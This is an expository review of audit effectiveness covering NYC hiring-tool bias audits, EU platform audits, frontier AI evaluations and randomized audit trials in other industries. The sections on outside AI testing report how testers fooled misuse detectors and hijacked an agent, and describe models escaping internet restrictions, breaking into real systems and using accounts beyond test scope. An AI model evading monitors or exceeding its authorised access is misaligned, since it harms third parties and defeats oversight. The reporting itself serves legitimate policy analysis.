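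Most employers lease their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the software works. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio, but will find it hard to explain why a ratio is low or what the vendor should change.

The rules also don't say exactly what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it. If a tool recommends men and women equally but recruiters mostly reject the women, an audit of the tool alone would miss a serious disparity that an audit of the whole decision would find. Some auditors have also delivered less than the rules seem to require. For example, Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity.

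### The audit of the enforcer

DCWP could have caught weak audits by reading them. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, called the agency's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

DCWP had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has established how many were actual violations, but the gap between the two counts is large, and DCWP had not followed its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

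The companies were also the easiest to check. They came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so an employer that had ignored the law altogether would not have been on either list.

For other employers, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received few. The low number is weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave it. Complaining was also difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits.

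DCWP was poorly equipped for the job it had been given. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found. This weakens its claim about the lack of evidence, because DCWP is unlikely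 to find many violations without looking for them.

The agency's approach changed in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research division for complex investigations. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October. These changes make enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but a generally tougher approach may not lead to penalties for unaudited hiring tools. Much of the agency's early attention under Levine went to pricing and subscriptions.

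### Has hiring become fairer?

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. None of the studies described above measured who got interviews or jobs before and after the law. The published impact ratios can't show the law's effect either, because employers choose whether to publish and there is no reliable record from before 2023. If average ratios rose from one year to the next, tools might have become fairer, or more employers might have withheld bad results.

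Some evidence suggests that the law changed what employers do. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers discuss whether they need the tools at all. Dropping a tool ends that tool's bias, but applicants benefit only if its replacement is fairer.

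Researchers could find out more by sending matched applications to the same companies for similar jobs in New York and in other cities. If the gap in callbacks between groups was smaller in New York, that would suggest that the law had helped, especially if the gap was smaller only at companies that used hiring software in the other cities. The comparison would be stronger with data from before July 2023, since New York employers may already have differed. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees.

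### How the European Union audits large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires independent audits every year, but it avoids several of the problems in New York. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table compares Local Law 144 with the Act's main provisions on audits, which are in Article 37.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
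|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies must have an audit | Each employer, in practice | The European Commission, which publishes a list |
| What the auditor examines | Impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Compliance with the platform's duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing risks to society |
| Result | Figures with no pass mark | An opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative |
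| After a bad result | The law requires no action | The platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act |

Null compliance does not arise because the Commission publishes the list, so anyone can see when a platform's report is missing. The Commission also receives the full reports, although platforms may remove confidential material from the public versions.

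The two laws share some weaknesses. Under both, the audited company can choose and pay its auditor, although the Act sets some limits, such as barring auditors who have recently sold the platform certain other services. The Act's audits also cover a much vaguer subject. Two auditors with the same hiring data should calculate the same impact ratio, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a platform has done enough to reduce the risks to children or elections. A positive opinion means that the auditor thinks the platform met its legal duties, and doesn't measure whether its users came to less harm.

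## Do AI companies act on what outside evaluators find?

The Digital Services Act gives platforms a month to say what they will do about their auditor's recommendations. No similar record of replies exists for frontier models, so researchers have to search public documents for signs that developers responded to outside findings. The main study of this kind is the Harvard Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. It found that companies had published no specific and proportionate response to 154 of 179 findings of significant risk (86%).

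### How the study counted responses

Casper's team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down.

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
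| Findings that also met the criteria for a significant risk | 179 |
| Findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

Each of the 211 findings had to come from empirical work, name a model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The last requirement makes it harder for companies to dismiss the findings as concerns they never shared.

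Requiring findings to name the company excludes some important work. For example, AISI once published results for four leading models without identifying them, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes. But outsiders can't check whether a company responded to a finding if they don't know which company the finding is about.

The study counts a company's action as a response only if it is a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company must also document the action publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose a university discovers that a chatbot gives forbidden instructions when the request is encoded. If the developer announces that it now decodes such requests before checking them, and credits the university, that counts as a response. An announcement of "improved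 safeguards" a month later would not count, because nobody could tell what changed or why. Decoding the requests without telling anyone would not count either, although it would protect people just as well.

The response also had to be proportionate to the hazard, which is partly a matter of judgement. A warning to users might be enough for some hazards but far too little for others.

The team also found public evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

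### What the 86% leaves open

Assuming every documented response worked, the companies fixed 14% of the significant problems if they did nothing else, and 100% if they fixed the rest without saying so. Neither extreme is likely, but the study can't show where between them the true figure falls.

Companies have several reasons to fix a fault without explaining it publicly. Details of a patched attack may help someone invent a variation on it, and admitting to a fault may lead to a lawsuit. A company may also have learned of the same problem from its own staff and see no reason to credit an outsider.

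Confidentiality also hides some responses. Brundage and colleagues note that contracts for outside evaluations are confidential and that developers often update a system without giving evaluators access to reassess it. An evaluator may therefore be unable to describe a fix, or may not know about it. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets.

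Other fixes arrive in the next model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) retested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with these requests, an improvement on their predecessors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had got worse and complied with almost any request, even without tricks to get round its safeguards. So at least two companies' models improved on a fault that outsiders were measuring. But the Belfer study would count this as no response unless the companies credited those outsiders.

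Selective publication could distort the 86% figure, as it can with bias audits. The figure is too high if evaluators seldom write up faults that companies have already fixed. But evaluators who want to keep their access to a company might publish only the faults it fixed, which would make the figure too low.

Two other details affect how to interpret the 86%. Companies had only a few months to respond publicly to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out. The findings are also not independent, since the average report contained two or three, and one large company that never credits outsiders could account for many of the 154.

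For the 25 findings that did get a response, the evidence is the company's own announcement. An announced fix may not work, and the company might have been planning the change anyway. The study's 14% is therefore the share of findings with a documented response, and the share of problems that were fixed because of outside evaluators could be higher or lower.

### What would be a fair comparison?

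A good company might not respond to every finding. It might be unable to reproduce the problem, or be about to withdraw the model. Evaluators often test a version without safeguards, and the product that customers use may already block the dangerous behaviour. A reasonable target would be the share of findings that need action in the view of an expert who fully understands the safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of that share, so it is hard to say how far below it 14% is.

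Data on how the same companies treat faults found by their own staff would also help. If a company fixed 90% of serious internal findings but only 40% of equally serious outside ones, it would be neglecting outside findings, whereas if it fixed 40% of both, it would be handling findings poorly in general. Only the companies have this information at present, but evaluators working inside them could collect it.

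Some faults would disappear without an outside report, so to estimate the effect of outside evaluations, researchers need to compare reported faults with similar ones that no outsider reported. They could find a set of faults in chatbots, report a random half to the developers, and test for all of them six months later. They would have to leave out any fault too dangerous to keep from the developer.

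A simpler study would choose 50 of the 154 problems with no documented response at random and try to reproduce them on the companies' current products. If 20 had disappeared, that would suggest the companies had fixed about 62 of the 154. Adding the 25 with documented responses would give 87 of 179, or roughly half. The retest wouldn't show why the problems had disappeared, but it would narrow the range a lot.

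### Fixes that followed outside tests

Companies and governments have described several cases in which outside testing led to a fix. The most detailed accounts are in two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 about their work with AISI and with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. At first CAISI thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

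AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer, from May to August 2025. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. AISI had unusually good access, including to the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous conversations. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its monitors.

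US CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the programs Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. Testers found that they could fool an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the detectors. Anthropic patched the first weakness. It responded to the second by redesigning the safeguard to deal with that whole class of attack, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

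| Tester and target | Company's response | Was the fix retested? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Fixed two flaws within one business day | No retest reported |
| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Several changes to products, monitors and enforcement | AISI tested the system repeatedly; no separate result for each fix |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's safeguards | Patched one weakness and redesigned a safeguard | The institutes tested later versions; no separate result for each fix |

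The biological case has the best evidence that the changes worked. OpenAI reports that AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings while developing them that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. In Anthropic's case, testers had recently used an automated system to produce another effective universal jailbreak, and the company was still using it to improve its safeguards when it published its post.

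Both governments supported these accounts. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts. Both agencies referred readers to the companies for the details. The testers didn't dispute the companies' accounts, but readers have no independent measurement of each repair.

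Measuring a fix's effect would mean comparing test results from before and after it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* asks companies to publish how a model performs with and without its safeguards. If a model helped with 80% of harmful requests without safeguards and 2% with them, readers could see how much the safeguards achieved and how much the model's safety depended on them. To check a fix, an evaluator could also run the original attack on the old and new versions of the model, then try new attacks of the same kind. Outside evaluators have mostly tested only models with safeguards already in place.

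Outside experts can also help a company build a safeguard without first finding a fault. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a program to detect conversations about nuclear misuse. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already uses the program on conversations with Claude, and that early data suggest it works well. A study that starts from published faults would miss such benefits.

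These cases show that developers sometimes act on outside findings, and can do so quickly. But the companies chose which cases to make public, and most of the findings were of faults they had strong reasons to fix anyway. A flaw that lets criminals take over customers' accounts is bad for business, and patching it costs little compared with delaying a major release. A company might react differently if evaluators found that its new model was too dangerous to sell.

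### When a release is restricted

Developers have restricted the release of some models because of what the models could do. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites Mythos as evidence that models had crossed thresholds that companies themselves considered too serious for release without strong restrictions. Knowledge of a model's abilities can therefore affect its release, but this example doesn't show whether a company would defer to an outsider who disagreed with it.

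Governments can also step in. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The export-control directive cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. These measures were much stronger than a patch, but they are weak evidence for the value of outside testing unless a test result prompted them, and the Index doesn't attribute them to one.

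### What companies promise

A company's response is easier to judge if the company said in advance what it would do. Several scorecards have assessed how clear such promises are and whether companies keep them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average company got just over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Like the Belfer study, this one relied on public information, which is a weakness because a company may have excellent security that it doesn't describe. Some secrecy about security is also sensible.

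Safety frameworks are only slightly more specific about dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. But the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them.

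Companies can more easily avoid acting on outside findings when their commitments are vague. Suppose a company's safety framework requires "appropriate safeguards" if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. An evaluator finds that it can, and the company adds a short warning to the model's instructions. The company can then say that it complied. If the framework had required safeguards that withstand 40 hours of expert attack, the evaluator could have tested whether they met that standard.

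The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades average the experts' judgements, so a different panel might have been more lenient.

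The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. An outside evaluator who finds that a model has reached such a limit therefore has less to hold the company to. The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety group, and that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

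Outsiders can't compare their results with the developer's for many Chinese models, because the developer hasn't published any. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

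### Harms that testing missed or caused

In 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during the company's internal testing and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the incident to show that most outside evaluators had little chance to examine internal systems, such as the restrictions that failed, because they tested models from outside the company before release.

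After its assessment in February and March, METR had identified the general danger, calling small rogue deployments plausible at OpenAI and three other companies. It did not predict that a model would break into another company during a test, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a specific warning. But the case suggests that a general finding may not lead anyone to check the particular safeguard that later fails.

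Outside testing has itself caused harm. In July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI, ran an exercise with an invented target whose name turned out to belong to a real website. The test was supposed to run offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

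AISI had a similar problem in the same month. It gave models internet access to download tools, but didn't tell them exactly what they could do online. AISI later identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services in unauthorised ways. AISI noticed three days after the test began, when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour.

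In both incidents, the testers had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so a secure testing environment mattered more. Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards to the environment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also promised to set clearer rules for monitoring and stopping tests.

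## What have audits and inspections achieved in other industries?

Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Older industries also have better evidence on what scrutiny achieves. Studies of AI audits mostly count problems found and repairs announced, while researchers in other fields have measured pollution, injuries, misused public money and hospital deaths. In the most convincing of these studies, a lottery decided who was audited or inspected.

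### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the required readings.

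*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
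| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers' |

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules to find out how reliable the usual audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a made-up figure would attract little attention.

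Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and may have been zero. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings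 nearly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while those slightly over the limit did little, so counting only passes and failures would have missed most of the reform's benefit. The pattern of cuts fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit.

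The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because it was too small to test them separately and the researchers expected them to depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund if nobody checks the readings, and a plant that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one whoever pays. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, since the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose sharply when the bonus began. But all of those auditors became eligible at once, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the trial's evidence. A government that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

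Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### Random safety inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace after a complaint or an accident. Its injury rate may be unusually high then and likely to fall anyway, so simply comparing injuries before and after inspections would overstate their effect. But California's safety agency also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The workplaces were single-location businesses in industries such as woodworking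 and metalworking, and the inspections took place from 1996 to 2006, according to Claims Journal (2012).

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Inspections fairly clearly reduced both, but the size of the reductions is uncertain. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

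A much larger study by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates, some of which the federal safety agency, OSHA, had picked for inspection by lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, the workplaces OSHA picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year they were picked and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, considers it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

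The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it picked and later inspected 24% of those it hadn't picked. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries. The earlier analysis estimated 0.8 fewer over four years. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA therefore spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, not counting employers' spending on improvements. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

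It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* compared workplaces above and below the injury rate at which OSHA put them on its inspection list. The rate of injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work fell in the calendar year after the inspections, but the study found no effect in later years or on other kinds of cases.

Inspections may also improve safety at workplaces that inspectors haven't visited. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* found that when OSHA inspected one of a company's sites, serious injuries at the company's other sites fell by 2.2% over the next four years. Managers may have fixed the same hazard at every site, or made the other sites safer because they expected inspectors to visit them next.

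### Random audits of Brazilian municipalities

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities in public lotteries and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to 15 auditors spent a week or two examining accounts and checking, for example, that building work had been done. The audit agency published the reports and sent them to the police and prosecutors.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities having their first audit with others in the same audit lottery that had already had one. It could not include municipalities without audits because there was no data on corruption there. Across 983 audits, auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the places with an earlier audit (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 13%). Officials might instead have learned to hide corruption better. The researchers found no shift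 from one type of corruption to another, but their data would not include fraud that auditors never discovered.

The prospect of punishment seems to explain much of the reduction. An audit made later legal action against local officials about 20% more likely, and in a model built by Avis and colleagues, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, corruption was 7.5% lower for each neighbour that had been audited, but there was no such effect in places without local media.

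Avis and colleagues describe another experiment in which the agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This cut the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, corruption fell at first, but the reduction faded in later rounds.

The Brazilian audits did not clearly reduce mismanagement, such as badly stored medical equipment. The estimated fall was 2.3%, but the true effect could have been as large as the effect on corruption. If the audits did reduce mismanagement less than corruption, it may be because mismanagement rarely led to legal action. *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, by Ferrali and Kim, studied the bureaucrats instead of the mayors. It found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though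 the same audits were effective at removing corrupt politicians.

### Hospital accreditation

Private organisations, usually the Joint Commission, accredit most US hospitals, and state officials review the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) compared the two groups using the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, according to Healthcare Dive. For surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups.

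The difference for medical patients was not statistically significant. If accreditation caused it, that would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a large benefit. But hospitals were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so even a clear difference might have had other causes. Accredited hospitals also had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, while patients reported slightly better experiences at the other hospitals.

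Pellegrini (2019) replied that accreditation can't improve every aspect of quality and that studies should measure what it is designed to improve. Of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 79% favoured accreditation or certification. That count is weak evidence, because it gives good and bad studies equal weight and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. The argument about which outcomes to measure is more reasonable, but patients may still expect accreditation to improve their chances of survival.

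*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Patients who arrived during an inspection were significantly less likely to die within 30 days than those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were there. This suggests that hospitals could do better than they usually did, and that an inspector who judged them by that week would have overestimated their usual care.

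Lam and colleagues compared one kind of inspection with another, so their result doesn't show that hospitals would be just as safe without inspections. The trials have a similar limitation. The Gujarat plants under the old rules still had audits, the Californian workplaces not picked in the lottery still had to obey safety law, and every Brazilian municipality in the study could expect an audit. The studies measure what better audits, or one more visit, add to an existing system. The whole system may achieve much more than that, but no trial has tested this by removing the system.

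### When governments do the auditing themselves

Private firms did the audits in Gujarat under public supervision, while government employees did the work in California and Brazil. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems to see when governments take the larger role. Eight were American and covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and three kinds of cybersecurity. The ninth was the European Union's system for large online platforms.

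Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more in industries with a few large companies, because an agency can inspect a handful of aircraft makers more easily than thousands of gadget makers. For aircraft, government bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors.

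Frontier AI looks more like aircraft by these criteria. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine companies' governance and security and run simpler tests of models. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this, though the researchers call their estimate a rough first attempt.

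The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works. Nine systems are also too few to separate the possible causes. A government might do most of the auditing in nuclear power because it is better at it, or because nuclear power began as a government programme. Some of the measurements are crude, such as counting Google News search results to measure how important the public considers an industry's risks. The comparison is a reasonable guide to which auditing jobs are too sensitive for an auditor that the company hires, but the evidence that changing the auditor's incentives reduces harm comes from Gujarat.

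### Conditions for an effective audit

The studies suggest five conditions that make audits more likely to reduce harm. The evidence is better for some than for others.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The audited organisation doesn't choose or pay the auditor | In Gujarat, the same firms reported more honestly when plants neither chose nor paid them | The trial introduced checks on auditors at the same time |
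| Someone checks the auditors' work | Repeat readings in Gujarat exposed false reports and made it possible to reward accuracy | The trial didn't test checks alone |
| Different people can measure the standard and get similar answers | Without this, the engineers in Gujarat could not have shown which reports were false | No study compared clear standards with vague ones |
| Bad results lead to penalties | The plants that faced the harshest penalties cut pollution most, and legal action seems to explain much of the effect in Brazil | Neither study varied the penalties at random |
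| Someone returns to check | The effect of a workplace inspection may fade, and hospitals did better only while inspectors were present | No study tested return visits alone |

Publicity is not on the list because its effect is hard to separate from the effect of penalties. Radio news seems to have influenced Brazilian mayors, but much of it was about other mayors' legal troubles.

The Belfer Center study of AI companies' responses compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It similarly concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs.

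### Which lessons apply to AI?

The lesson about incentives probably applies best to AI, because it concerns auditors and their clients more than the technology. An evaluator who needs a developer's goodwill has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who needs a dye factory's business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, much like the one in Gujarat, though a fund alone would reproduce only one of the four changes in the trial.

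Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier models than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous abilities, choosing among them at random would achieve little, and the developer would soon know all three well. A public body with its own staff may be more practical. Hiring software has many more vendors and possible auditors, so random assignment could work there.

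Checking the auditors is also possible, but more complicated. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, typically ten days after the auditor. A second AI evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. The two might still disagree for honest reasons, such as how to count cheating, which changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. Paying evaluators to match each other's results would reward them for choosing the same method, even if it was a bad one. They would first have to agree on the method, version and budget, and matching results would show only that they had followed the method correctly.

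The biggest thing AI auditing lacks is settled standards. The limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model may deceive its users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that certifying a system at one moment fails when the system keeps changing. A yearly audit may suit a textile plant that uses the same boiler for years, but not a model that its developer may soon change or replace.

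Unannounced visits are also harder with AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have cleaned up for the day, so the engineers' surprise visits were useful. An AI model may recognise a test even if the company doesn't know the date. The closest equivalent to a surprise visit is to review samples of real use.

Audits meant to prevent rare AI disasters are harder to evaluate than workplace inspections. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% change with 818 workplaces because people in dangerous industries get hurt often. Suppose each AI company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits halve it. Researchers would need to observe about 4,700 company-years with audits and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten companies in each group, the study would take more than 460 years. Researchers will have to measure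 something more frequent, such as security breaches or the time experts need to get round a safeguard, and then argue that it reflects the risk of catastrophe. Companies may also learn to improve their results on that measure without reducing the risk.

The size of the effects doesn't transfer to AI either. A 9% fall in injuries is well worth $3,400 per inspection, but a 9% fall in the chance of a catastrophe would leave most of the risk in place. An AI audit could reduce the risk by much more than 9% if it found a serious fault that nobody else had noticed, or by much less if the developer ignored its findings.

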